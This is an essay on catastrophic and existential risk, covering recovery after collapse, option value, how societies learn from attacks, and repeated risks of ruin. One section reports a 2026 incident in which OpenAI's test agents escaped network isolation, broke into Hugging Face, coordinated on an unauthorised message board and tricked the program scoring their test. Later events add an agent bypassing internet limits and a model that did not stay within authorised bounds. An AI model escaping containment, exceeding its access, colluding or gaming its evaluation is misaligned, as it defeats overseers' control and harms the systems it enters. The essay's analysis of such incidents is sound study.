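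The history of exploration gives some reason to doubt that survivors could feed themselves. More than 100 fit, well-equipped men of the Franklin expedition died after becoming stranded in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt there, though the Inuit had lived there for millennia. Rodriguez answers that one to two billion people already live by subsistence farming. If even a tenth of them kept their land and tools, well over 50 million people would probably still know how to feed themselves.

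She also offers a calculation. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the same 99% risk gives a 45% chance of extinction, but Rodriguez doubts that so large a group would face such poor odds.

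The low estimate of extinction risk depends mostly on the groups failing independently, as she acknowledges. Adding a 1% chance of some shared cause that kills every group, such as a lasting failure of the world's crops, raises the chance of extinction in the first example from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 100. Splitting the survivors into more groups would not reduce this shared risk. Droughts and local quarrels are mostly independent, so the assumption is reasonable for them. It is much less reasonable for a deliberate attack, because an attacker who wanted to kill all the survivors would look for a weapon that reached everybody, or keep releasing new ones.

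Rodriguez calls her work a first step. She spent five to ten hours on whether people could survive without modern food, water and power, relying on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews with experts. Her estimates also leave out technological stagnation and permanent dystopia, either of which could prevent recovery even if people survived.

MacAskill goes further and argues that survivors would probably rebuild industry. As A Happier World summarises his case, a disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave 80 million people, about as many as lived in 2500 BC. Unlike the people of 2500 BC, they would have libraries, buildings and machines that they could take apart and copy, and some of them would be chemists or engineers. Recovery might take centuries. His main worry is that the easiest-to-reach coal is disappearing. In a 2022 post, he noted that Lewis Dartnell, who has written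 about rebuilding civilization from scratch, had concluded that industrialising again without fossil fuels would be difficult. MacAskill therefore sees leaving coal in the ground as a safeguard against collapse as well as a climate policy. Clover (2022), reviewing *What We Owe the Future*, thought that many readers would find this reason for decarbonisation absurd or too abstract.

Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, is less confident. He estimated that, under good conditions, it usually took about 2,000 years to get from hunting and gathering to established farming, another 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial state, and another 500 to reach modern industry. The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Pre-industrial states arose independently in several parts of the world, so Jehn thinks survivors would probably reach that stage again. But the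 industrial revolution arguably began only once, in Britain, and historians still dispute why. Easily mined coal and metals would also be scarcer the second time, although survivors could melt down metal from ruined cities.

Much of the gap between "centuries" and 5,000 years comes from the starting point. Jehn begins with hunter-gatherers who have to develop everything again, and MacAskill begins with people who can read instructions. Borrowed knowledge can make development much faster. In China, the share of workers in farming fell from about 80% to 25% in 50 years because the country could use technology that others had already developed. Jehn assumes that survivors of a collapse would lack this help. Survivors would have some of it if enough books, tools and teachers remained, though manuals for machines that need a global supply chain might be of little use. The dispute is largely about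 how much knowledge would outlast the first few generations, and neither side has much direct evidence. A Happier World notes that no collapse on record has killed more than 20% of the world's population.

Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse*, accepts much of the optimists' case. In a comment on A Happier World's script, he said that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery were both unlikely but could not be ruled out. He thought it mattered more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse for future progress than today's. For example, a population can regain its numbers and its factories under a government that nobody can remove.

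A society that recovers very slowly could also lose the lesson. If an engineered disease caused the collapse and the survivors' descendants redeveloped the science of biology 5,000 years later, they might have only legends about what went wrong. They would have people able to learn and the power to act, but without the evidence they could repeat the mistake.

### Irreversibility and the value of keeping a choice open

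The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), distinguished two meanings of "irreversible" that are narrower than the trivial sense in which every loss is irreversible because time does not run backwards. In the first, an action is irreversible because it closes off choices that people might want later, when they know more. In the second, it destroys something that money or a substitute cannot replace. Sunstein thought the first meaning suited climate change best and the second suited extinct animals. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), an earlier article, proposed separate precautionary principles for irreversible harms and for catastrophic ones, which fits the difference between whether a society can recover from a harm and how large the harm is.

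The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of keeping choices open in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Their example was whether to develop a natural area. If development cannot be undone and better information is coming, the expected benefit of developing now overstates the case for it, because it ignores the chance to decide later with that information. This is true even for a decision-maker with no special dislike of risk. Economists call the extra value of waiting "option value", or "quasi-option value" in Arrow and Fisher's version.

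An invented example shows the arithmetic. A government laboratory has found a new method for altering viruses. There is an 80% chance that the method is harmless, in which case publishing it is worth $100 million in medical benefits. There is a 20% chance that it would help people build weapons, in which case publication does $300 million of damage. Nobody can unpublish it. The expected value of publishing now is

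0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = $20 million

This is better than never publishing, which is worth nothing. But suppose that a one-year review would reveal which case is true, and that the delay would reduce the medical benefits to $90 million. The government could then publish only if the method was harmless:

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 = $72 million

Waiting is worth $52 million more than publishing at once, so the government should be willing to pay up to that much for the review. If the review could reveal nothing, waiting would only delay the benefits. If the government could withdraw the method before anyone misused it, it would have less reason to wait.

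The calculation also assumes that nobody else will make the decision first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a foreign laboratory finds and publishes the same method during the year. If the method is dangerous, waiting then prevents the damage only half the time:

0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 300 = $42 million

The advantage of waiting falls from $52 million to $22 million, and it disappears once the chance of foreign publication passes about 87%, because a government that waits keeps its choice open only to the extent that others wait too.

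Option value can count against precautions as well as for them. Sunstein noted that money spent preventing a harm may be as impossible to recover as the thing it protects. A government that permanently closes a research field gives up the discoveries it would have produced, and the specialists who could have restarted it retire. A temporary halt with a review date preserves more choices than a permanent ban, provided the danger does not arrive before the review.

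## How societies learn from attacks they survive

Learning from an attack requires a loop of five steps. An attack occurs, the victims detect it, investigators diagnose why it succeeded, and whoever is in charge corrects the weakness by changing a rule, a machine or a habit. The next attack shows whether the correction worked.

A society can keep its investigators, its evidence and its power to act and still fail at any of these steps. A shopkeeper will notice a broken window, but a company may never discover that a spy copied its designs. Diagnosis can fail even when investigators have looked at the cause. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) describes a software failure in which several engineers reviewed the configuration change responsible and dismissed it as irrelevant.

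Organisations also fail to act on the lessons they draw. Sillito and Pope reviewed 13 reports that companies such as GitHub, Cloudflare and Slack published about their own serious failures. The reports listed 50 lessons, but only 29 had a planned action. The study is preliminary and covers software failures in general rather than attacks, and some firms may have recorded their plans elsewhere. But these companies had a formal routine for learning from failure, which many organisations lack.

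The loop takes time, and attackers don't wait for it:

attacks before the correction = attacks per year × years needed to correct

If there are 25 attacks a year and a weakness takes five years to fix, 125 attacks exploit it in the meantime. When attacks are rare, it is harder to tell whether a new rule works, because a quiet spell may be luck. If attacks arrive at random at an average of r a year, the chance of a year with none is exp(−r) even when the rule does nothing. At 25 attacks a year that chance is about 1 in 70 billion, so a quiet year is very strong evidence that something has changed. At one attack every two years the chance is 61%, so a quiet year is almost no evidence of change. Real attacks tend to come in bursts, which makes long lulls more common than this formula implies.

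### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

Four days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979), in a letter to *American Scientist* titled *Trial Without Error*, defended learning from mistakes. He opposed a rule he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything new without a guarantee against harm. Nobody can know in advance how a new thing will turn out, so the rule forbids everything new. He thought it would have blocked the steam engine. Fewer trials also mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more old errors go uncorrected.

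Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which stops evils before they occur, from resilience, the capacity to overcome them afterwards. He wanted a balance that leaned towards resilience. In energy policy this meant relying on several sources of power, and he said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry. Having several sources also limits how much damage an attack on any one of them can do.

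He also argued that anticipation can make the worst case worse. Guarding against every conceivable risk costs so much that small organisations can't compete, and large ones take over. The large organisations all respond to a surprise in the same way, which he expected to be "as wrong as it is late", and they have already spent the resources they would need to improvise. Harmful surprises become rarer, but those that happen are more likely to be catastrophic. The letter contains no measurements to support this, but the mechanism is plausible. For example, if every airport uses the same scanner, a weapon that gets past one will get past them all.

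The argument needs some adjustment before it applies to attacks, because a bombing has no benefit comparable to the electricity a new reactor produces even if it has accidents. With attacks, the "trial" is the decision to leave an activity open, such as letting passengers board an aircraft without a search, and the "error" is the attack, which reveals the harm that this openness allows.

Wildavsky's later book, *Searching for Safety* (1988), accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, by the sociologist James Short (1990), reports that the book considers anticipation the better strategy only when people can both predict what will happen and know what to do about it. If either kind of knowledge is missing, Wildavsky preferred to rely more on resilience, because prevention might do more harm than good.

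An earlier essay, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978), has a different test for when to anticipate a danger. It considers a society so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. Such a society "would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". This test depends on the damage, while the book's test depends on knowledge, so the two can give opposite answers. A designed pathogen that nobody has seen before fails the book's test, because nobody can predict it or be sure what would stop it, but the 1978 test would still call for anticipating it.

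### His reply on irreversible disaster

In a 1979 letter, Wildavsky argued that the advice to "be conservative" when the consequences would be serious counts the same fear twice. A risk assessment already multiplies the probability of each outcome by some measure of how awful it would be, so the result reflects the assessor's aversion to disaster before anyone adds a margin for caution. This advice is milder than the view of some advocates of caution that even the smallest chance of irreversible disaster outweighs everything else.

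Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would kill 500 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.5. An assessor who thinks mass deaths are especially terrible counts each death as two, which raises the figure to one. A minister then asks for a conservative estimate, and the assessor doubles the figure again. The final estimate is two, four times the expected number of deaths, although nobody decided that a fourfold weight was right.

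The objection is fair against padding of this kind. It has less force against an assessor who counts the loss once, without inflating its probability, and still finds it large enough to dominate the assessment. Wildavsky also argues that conceivable evils are endless compared with those that have occurred, so a society that guards against them all will have no resources left for the ones that arrive. That is a good reason to guard against only a few, and he was willing to guard against the "most likely or most dangerous" evils. He expected society to counter whatever it had missed "as and after it occurred", but an unrecoverable attack may leave no society to do so.

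Reviewers raised other difficulties. Wildavsky had argued that society keeps getting safer despite new hazards, and concluded that the safety benefits of new things outweigh their dangers. Short replied that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, and that much of the improvement came from public health monitoring by governments more active than Wildavsky would have liked. He also objected that Wildavsky's argument assumes companies' short-term interests are compatible with the kind of trial and error that makes people safer, which research has seldom supported. He trusted governments no more than companies, because they often conceal information and cut corners to avoid short-term costs. Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety* in the *Cato Journal*, was more sympathetic but thought that good risk management needs both strategies. He considered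 prevention useful for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, but thought a general capacity to respond might be a better use of resources for unfamiliar ones.

### Four obstacles to learning by trial and error

Morone and Woodhouse agreed with much of this, and their preface thanks Wildavsky for his encouragement. They accepted that errors are inevitable in complex decisions and that correcting them is how governments improve. But they identified four features of environmental hazards that make trial and error unusually difficult, and each has a counterpart among attacks:

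| Obstacle | Morone and Woodhouse's example | A comparable attack |
|---|---|---|
| One trial covers a huge area | A policy error that causes a cancer epidemic | The release of a contagious pathogen |
| The effects are irreversible | Polluted groundwater that takes centuries to recover | The theft of secrets that nobody can make secret again |
| Feedback is slow | The pesticide DDT, whose harm took about 25 years to establish | A spy who reads a government's files for years |
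| There are too many hazards to watch | More than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use | Undiscovered flaws in thousands of computer programs |

Huge trials and irreversible effects make an error very damaging or permanent. Slow feedback and sheer numbers prevent people from noticing the error, and can do so even when each harm is small. Slow feedback also increases the total damage. If a poison does the same damage each year, it will have done 25 times as much after 25 years as after one.

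Regulators with too many hazards to handle cannot easily rank them and deal with the worst first. Morone and Woodhouse quoted a group of risk assessors who pointed out that nobody has the information needed for such a ranking, and that collecting it might overwhelm the regulators. Attackers can also make a ranking wrong by responding to it, as in Brown and Cox's example of the five possible attacks.

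Three Mile Island had none of the four problems to a serious degree. The accident exposed faults in management, maintenance, operation and design. It was a financial disaster for the plant's owner, but it exposed the average resident within fifty miles to less radiation than 1% of a normal year's background dose.

### Hijacking and the passenger search

Aircraft hijacking should be an easy case for the learning loop. Hijackings were frequent and immediately obvious, and the damage seldom went beyond one aircraft. Between 1968 and 1972, hijackers seized or tried to seize well over a hundred American airliners. Many wanted to go to Cuba, and the aircraft and passengers usually came home safely.

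The problem was also easy to diagnose, since people were walking onto aircraft with guns, but correcting it took about five years. Airlines resisted searching every passenger because they expected the searches to lose them more money and annoy more customers than the detours did. In November 1972, three hijackers threatened to crash a Southern Airways jet into a nuclear reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) soon ordered airlines to screen all passengers and their hand luggage from 5 January 1973.

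American hijackings fell from about thirty in 1972 to one or two in 1973. The drop was too steep to be chance, but it doesn't prove that the new rule requiring passenger searches caused it. Within weeks of that rule, in February 1973, the United States and Cuba also agreed to prosecute hijackers or send them back, so hijackers lost their favourite destination.

Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), asked what else changed when hijacking became harder. They used quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 and a method called vector autoregression, which models several series together:

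attacks of one type this quarter = effect of past attacks of every type + effect of current policies + chance

Because the model includes every type of attack at once, it can show when a policy reduces one type and increases another. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats, but other hostage-takings and assassinations increased. Fortifying embassies reduced seizures of buildings but increased assassinations. Defenders had corrected the weakness that attackers used last, and some attackers switched to other kinds of attack. Counts of incidents do not show whether the change was an improvement, since a country might reasonably prefer one assassination to the hijacking of an aircraft with a hundred people aboard.

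For *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (2005), Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero collected data on 1,101 hijacking attempts worldwide between 1931 and 2003, with the fullest information for the 828 before 1986. They used survival analysis, a technique doctors use to study how long patients live after treatment, to test whether policies lengthened the time until the next attempt. New attempts became less likely after airports introduced metal detectors and put police at checkpoints. Fewer people tried to divert aircraft to Cuba once Cuba made hijacking a crime.

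The same study found that attackers learn as well. The rate of hijacking rose after a cluster of attempts, but only if those attempts had succeeded. The policies also had a significant effect on hijackers without terrorist aims, but not on terrorists. Enders and Sandler, however, found that metal detectors did reduce hijackings by transnational terrorists. The two studies used different data and methods, and an effect on terrorist hijackings would be harder to detect because there were fewer of them. Still, searches at the gate could plausibly deter hijackers who wanted free passage to Havana more than those who were willing to die.

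### Flight 93

Crews had also learned from decades of hijackings to cooperate. Hijackers normally wanted to land somewhere, so a calm crew that did as they asked would probably get everyone home. American airlines trained their staff to do this. On 11 September 2001, the hijackers wanted to crash the aircraft, and training that had been sensible for earlier hijackings helped them.

*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) gives the timings for United Airlines Flight 93. It left Newark at 8:42, more than 25 minutes late. The first aircraft hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 and a second hit it at 9:03. At 9:24 the pilots received a warning about cockpit intruders, and at 9:26 the captain asked for confirmation. The hijackers attacked at 9:28.

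Passengers and crew then telephoned their families and colleagues and learned what had happened in New York. They concluded that their hijackers did not intend to land, and decided to fight. They began their assault on the cockpit at 9:57, 71 minutes after the first crash and 29 minutes after the hijacking of their aircraft. At 10:03 the aircraft crashed in a field in Pennsylvania, about twenty minutes' flying time from Washington. All forty passengers and crew died, but the hijackers did not reach their target.

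The people on Flight 93 went through detection, diagnosis and correction in half an hour, whereas passenger screening had taken about five years. They had several advantages over a regulator. The evidence was on television, the few people who had to agree were in the same cabin, and the correction required no equipment. They also had time, mostly because their flight had left late. If all four aircraft had struck at 8:46, they could not have learned from the other three.

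The new habit of resisting attackers lasted. In December 2001, passengers and crew overpowered a man who was trying to light a bomb in his shoe on a flight to Miami. Airlines also fitted reinforced cockpit doors, which kept intruders out but also let one pilot lock out the other. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard.

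### The 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing its agents' skill at computer security. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then entered Hugging Face's. No person had told them to do this. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an outside investigation, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be separate had been using an unauthorised message board. They spent much of their joint effort on tricking the program that scored the test.

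Detection was slow. The behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's report on OpenAI's findings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials after an internal investigation, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and only then realised that its own agents were responsible.

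OpenAI concluded that alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend, had failed as much as security. This affects the fix, because a stronger barrier doesn't make an agent less ready to look for a way through it.

Outsiders examined only part of the evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although the behaviour had begun in May. Their report could therefore explain the attack much better than its origins.

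METR later said that a fuller inquiry would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and reproduce what they did, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. One reader commenting on a LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after American air crashes, required by law if companies would not agree to it. Aviation is a useful precedent because airlines cannot limit which days of a disaster investigators study.

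In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI promises tighter controls on networks and access, regular automated security tests, more monitoring of the models' written reasoning, changes to training and a central team for responding to incidents. OpenAI also states that safeguards already in use on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The agents had been running with reduced safeguards, so the failure seems to have resulted less from ignorance than from a decision about where to apply a known precaution.

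Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had also paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning (training by reward) meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, two days after the technical report appeared.

The next test of these corrections came on 20 September. An agent in a training run got past a restriction on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to summer incidents in which agents probed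 American government websites, so the new breach may not have been the only reason.

The September breach did far less damage than the July attack, and OpenAI disclosed it within days, whereas the behaviour behind the July attack had gone on for over two months. Detection and response had apparently improved. But less than four weeks after the company published its plan, another agent had reached the internet against instructions, so containment had not improved enough. There is also some evidence that the deeper problem remained. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

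Outsiders cannot tell from a single breach how well the new controls work overall. They would also need to know how many training runs took place and how many attempts the controls stopped. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the METR investigators, giving a personal view, called the July attack a major warning shot that might be the last. There was another, much smaller warning in September, and nobody knows how many more there will be.

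### Survivable attacks that are hard to learn from

Attacks that go unnoticed are the hardest to learn from, however small they are. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management found that intruders had spent roughly a year inside its network and copied security-clearance files on about 21.5 million people, including the fingerprints of 5.6 million. The agency could repair its computers but not replace the fingerprints. If the intruders had been a little more careful, it might never have discovered the breach.

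Other attacks are obvious but leave the cause in doubt. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI closed the case more than eight years later, concluding that the culprit was a government scientist who had since died. A committee of the National Research Council then found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Screening laboratory staff makes sense as a response if the FBI was right, but would do little if it was wrong.

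Learning also stalls when the people who could fix a weakness do not bear the losses it causes. The harm may then recur for years even though everyone agrees on its cause. Airlines put up with hijacking while they lost little more than fuel and time to it. In the NotPetya attack, the companies whose computers failed lost less than their customers, who had no control over those computers.

Even a society with none of these problems can fail to learn if attacks come too quickly. A hundred bombs exploding within a minute might kill no more people than a hundred spread over ten years, but nobody would have time to learn from the first explosion how to prevent the rest.

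## Why unrecoverable harm seems to require prevention

A society that survives an attack may learn from it late or badly, but it can try. After an attack that ends civilization nobody remains to try, and several writers on catastrophic risk have concluded that governments must stop such attacks before the first one succeeds. The argument for that conclusion has five premises:

1. Trial and error corrects a policy only after somebody has seen it fail.
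2. After unrecoverable harm, nobody can correct anything.
3. No other source of knowledge can take the place of that failure.
4. Without prevention, a first successful attack is likely enough to matter.
5. Preventive control would work, and would cost less than the risk it removes.

The argument needs all five premises. If small attacks revealed enough about large ones, governments could learn from the small ones. If the chance of a first success were one in a trillion, they could reasonably do nothing. Evidence about small attacks, experiments and models is needed to judge whether governments can learn enough without suffering a failure, and the record of surveillance and bans is needed to judge whether the benefits of control outweigh its drawbacks. The other three premises can be tested largely by logic and arithmetic.

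### From reactors to extinction

The philosopher Robert Goodin made an early version of the argument in *No Moral Nukes* (1980), an article against nuclear power. He held that trial and error suits a technology only if its errors are small enough that learning from them doesn't do too much harm, and show up soon enough for people to correct them. He thought nuclear power met neither condition, because a plant that can have a small accident can also have a large one, and radiation leaking from a waste store may harm people for years before anyone notices.

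Goodin's argument also applies to disasters that don't cause extinction. When a region is contaminated, a government and investigators remain outside it, and regulators did learn from the later accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Goodin objected that such accidents do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn.

In 2002, Bostrom rejected trial and error for existential risks because nobody could learn from the error. He also doubted that institutions and moral habits formed by ordinary disasters would work against existential ones, since nobody has witnessed an existential disaster and people's fear may not match the danger. In *Existential Risk* (2013), he wrote that societies would have to get their precautions "sufficiently right the first time". He called this a tall order and warned that clumsy attempts could increase the total risk, for instance by giving governments an excuse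 for aggression or for oppressive security agencies. Bostrom, a leading advocate of prevention, therefore treats the fifth premise as uncertain.

Toby Ord, another philosopher, gave the argument its best-known recent form in *The Precipice* (2020). Societies usually base their level of protection on the damage they have already seen, but Ord argues that this cannot work for existential risks. Governments will sometimes have to act long in advance and at great expense, before anyone knows whether the danger is real.

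In *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, Burton restates the problem using ideas from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. Errors are harmful, so people and animals reduce the number they make by "learning to learn", which means forming habits that solve a whole class of problems. A locksmith who has opened fifty kinds of lock makes fewer mistakes with the next one. The locksmith got that skill by practicing on the earlier locks, but people need a similar skill for existential risks without having had the practice.

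### One learning curve and two damage ceilings

An invented example shows how much the damage ceiling changes the value of learning. Suppose the first attack of some kind has a 0.5 chance of success. Defenders study every attempt, successful or not, and each one cuts the next attacker's chance by a fifth, to 0.4, then 0.32, and so on. If the attempts never stop, the expected number of successes is

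0.5 + 0.4 + 0.32 + … = 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 2.5

If each successful attack destroys a district of 20,000 people, the attacks kill an average of 50,000 people in total. This is a terrible loss, but a country can bear it, and by the eleventh attempt the attacker's chance of success falls to about 5%. Most people would say that this country's security policy eventually worked.

If a single success ends civilization, the average number of successes no longer matters. The country needs every attempt to fail, and the chance of that is

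0.5 × 0.6 × 0.68 × … ≈ 0.05

The same defenders, learning at the same speed, now have about a 95% chance of losing everything. Faster learning helps less than one might expect:

| Cut in the attacker's chance after each attempt | Expected successes | Chance that no attack ever succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 2.5 | 5% |
| One half | 1 | 29% |
| All of it | 0.5 | 50% |

Defenders who learned everything from a single attempt would still have only a 50% chance of avoiding a successful attack, because they must face the first attempt with the defences they already have. Better starting defences make a much larger difference. If the first attack has a 1% chance of succeeding instead of 50%, and defenders again cut that chance by only a fifth each time, the chance that no attack ever succeeds rises to 95%.

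### Does a failure have to come first?

In the example, defenders can learn from failed attacks, but on a strict reading of the first premise they could not. Each attempt would keep a 0.5 chance of success, so the chance of surviving ten attempts would be 1 in 1,024.

The strict reading is false, because governments also change their rules after warning events such as failed attacks and near misses. The Oak Ridge hijackers never hit the reactor they threatened, yet the order to search passengers soon followed. A more defensible version of the premise is that trial and error needs some failure, but not necessarily the worst one. The argument for prevention then depends more on the third premise, because its defenders have to show that small failures provide too little information about large ones.

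Some rules that apply only after a failure also make people careful beforehand. Liability is the main example. A company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to avoid the first one. The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well where companies understand their own risks better than regulators do, and it requires less administration because courts act only when somebody is harmed. It works poorly where victims are unlikely to sue or the harm exceeds what the injurer can pay.

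Suppose a company with assets of $50 million runs a 1% yearly risk of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. A filter costing $1 million a year would reduce the risk to 0.1%. The filter prevents an average of $90 million of damage a year, so society should want it. But the company cannot pay out more than it owns, and the filter reduces its own expected payments by only

(0.01 − 0.001) × $50 million = $450,000 a year

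A company that cared only about money would not buy the filter. Compulsory insurance can help, but only up to the amount insurers can pay. Beyond that amount, the company has no more financial reason to prevent a worse accident than a smaller one. The owners presumably don't want to die in a global catastrophe, but their deaths would be a tiny part of the harm.

Liability mostly affects the laboratory or supplier whose carelessness helps an attacker. Criminal punishment is meant to deter the attacker, but it has a similar limit. A court cannot punish someone who kills a billion people more severely than someone who kills a hundred, and it cannot punish someone who dies in the attack.

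A related problem is that each country has a reason to leave the expense of reducing existential risk to others. Bostrom calls reducing the risk a global public good, meaning that everybody benefits whether or not they helped pay for it. *Existential Risk* adds that most of the people who would benefit have not been born, so even a world government acting for people alive today would capture only a small fraction of the value.

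### Is there time to act once the harm has begun?

The second premise is true by definition, but people can still dispute whether a particular attack would cause unrecoverable harm. Optimists about rebuilding after a collapse, for example, would not count many nuclear wars as unrecoverable.

Burton objects instead that Bostrom's categories encourage people to picture a catastrophe as a single event that either happens or does not, and to neglect the process that leads up to it. An asteroid that will hit the Earth within fifty years is already on its way. Estimating the chance of an impact therefore partly means estimating whether such an asteroid exists, and astronomers can look for it. Similarly, a group preparing an attack has either begun to buy equipment or has not.

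Burton considers the reply that people could use probabilities to compare risks, then study the processes behind a risk when they want to stop it. He doubts they could keep these two ways of thinking separate for long, because much of their reasoning is unconscious. He offers little evidence for this, and analysts routinely combine the two approaches, as when an engineer estimates the chance that a dam will fail and also inspects it for cracks.

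A completed extinction would still be irreversible, but the objection draws attention to how long the harm takes to complete, because people may be able to correct their policy during that time. Suppose an attack infects 1,000 people with a new disease, and infections double every four days. After about 40 days, a million people have caught it. If the authorities realise only then what is happening, they have about seven more weeks before infections could reach four billion, even if nobody's behaviour slows the spread. That might be enough time for people to stay at home, but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

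Some catastrophes might leave no time to respond. In their preprint *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study this possibility mathematically for AI agents that act in the financial system. If many institutions use agents built on the same model, one fault can affect them all at once. Nagaraj and Lee prove that no monitoring or intervention while the agents are running can change the probability of eventually suffering an irreversible event. That probability depends only on the hazard rate, the rate at which such events arrive.

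The result depends on two assumptions. One, which they call commit-exogeneity, makes the arrival of the irreversible event independent of what the monitors do. The other is that reviewers cannot intercept the irreversible action. A simple version with a constant hazard rate λ shows how much follows from them:

chance of no event in t years = exp(−λt)

Monitoring does not appear in the formula, so at a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is about 37% however good the monitors are. Halving the hazard rate beforehand raises that chance to 61%. But if the second assumption is wrong and monitors can stop nine out of ten irreversible actions, the effective rate falls to 0.1% a year and the chance rises to 90%.

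The mathematics therefore cannot show whether monitoring works against a real danger. The assumptions are plausible for a computer that executes an order in a millisecond, but they fit poorly with a plot that takes five people a year to prepare, because police can stop the attack before its irreversible step by finding the workshop. Nagaraj and Lee call their paper preliminary and its numbers illustrative.

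They also conclude that prevention lasts longer than detection. If developers remove a dangerous capability from the agents altogether, it stays removed however skilled attackers become, whereas a detection system has to keep improving as they do. But when firms are exposed to each other's failures, each spends too little on prevention because much of the benefit goes to the others. They mainly recommend reducing the number of institutions that depend on any one model. This must be done in advance, but it works by lowering the damage ceiling and requires no surveillance of possible attackers.

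### Repeated risks of ruin

The fourth premise, that a first success is likely enough to matter, gets much of its support from repetition. If each exposure to a danger carries an independent chance p of ruin, then

chance of surviving n exposures = (1 − p)ⁿ

As n grows, the chance of survival falls towards zero for any fixed p above zero. Taleb and colleagues give the example of a risk of one in ten thousand. After 10,000 exposures the chance of survival is 37%, and after 46,000 it is 1%. At one exposure a year, the danger would take thousands of years to build up. But if a thousand laboratories each took the risk once a year, the chance of survival would fall to one half in about seven years.

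Taleb and colleagues think people overlook how small risks of ruin add up because they judge each risk as a one-off. If taking a small chance of ruin is reasonable once, it seems equally reasonable the next time, and a long series of such decisions ends in ruin. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) explains why the danger is greater for a whole group than for its members. Suppose a hundred villages each have a 1% chance of being wiped out by fire in any year. On average one burns each year, and people from the others can resettle it, so the region can go on indefinitely. A village with no neighbours faces the same annual risk, but nobody can resettle it after a fire, so it has only a 37% chance of lasting a century. The average across many villages in one year is therefore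 a poor guide to what happens over many years to one village, or to humanity as a whole, which also has no neighbours to resettle it.

The same book argues, less convincingly, that humans would not have lasted millions of years if they had tolerated even small risks to everyone. Bostrom points out that people probably had no power to create an existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century. Earlier generations therefore cannot have survived by refusing to take such risks.

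### When survival remains possible

Ruin is certain in the long run if the risk stays the same, but it may not be if the risk falls. Let p₁ be the risk in the first year, p₂ the risk in the second, and so on. The chance of surviving forever is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If no single year's risk is 100%, this product is above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. This is because 1 − p is very close to exp(−p) when p is small, so the whole product is close to exp(−sum).

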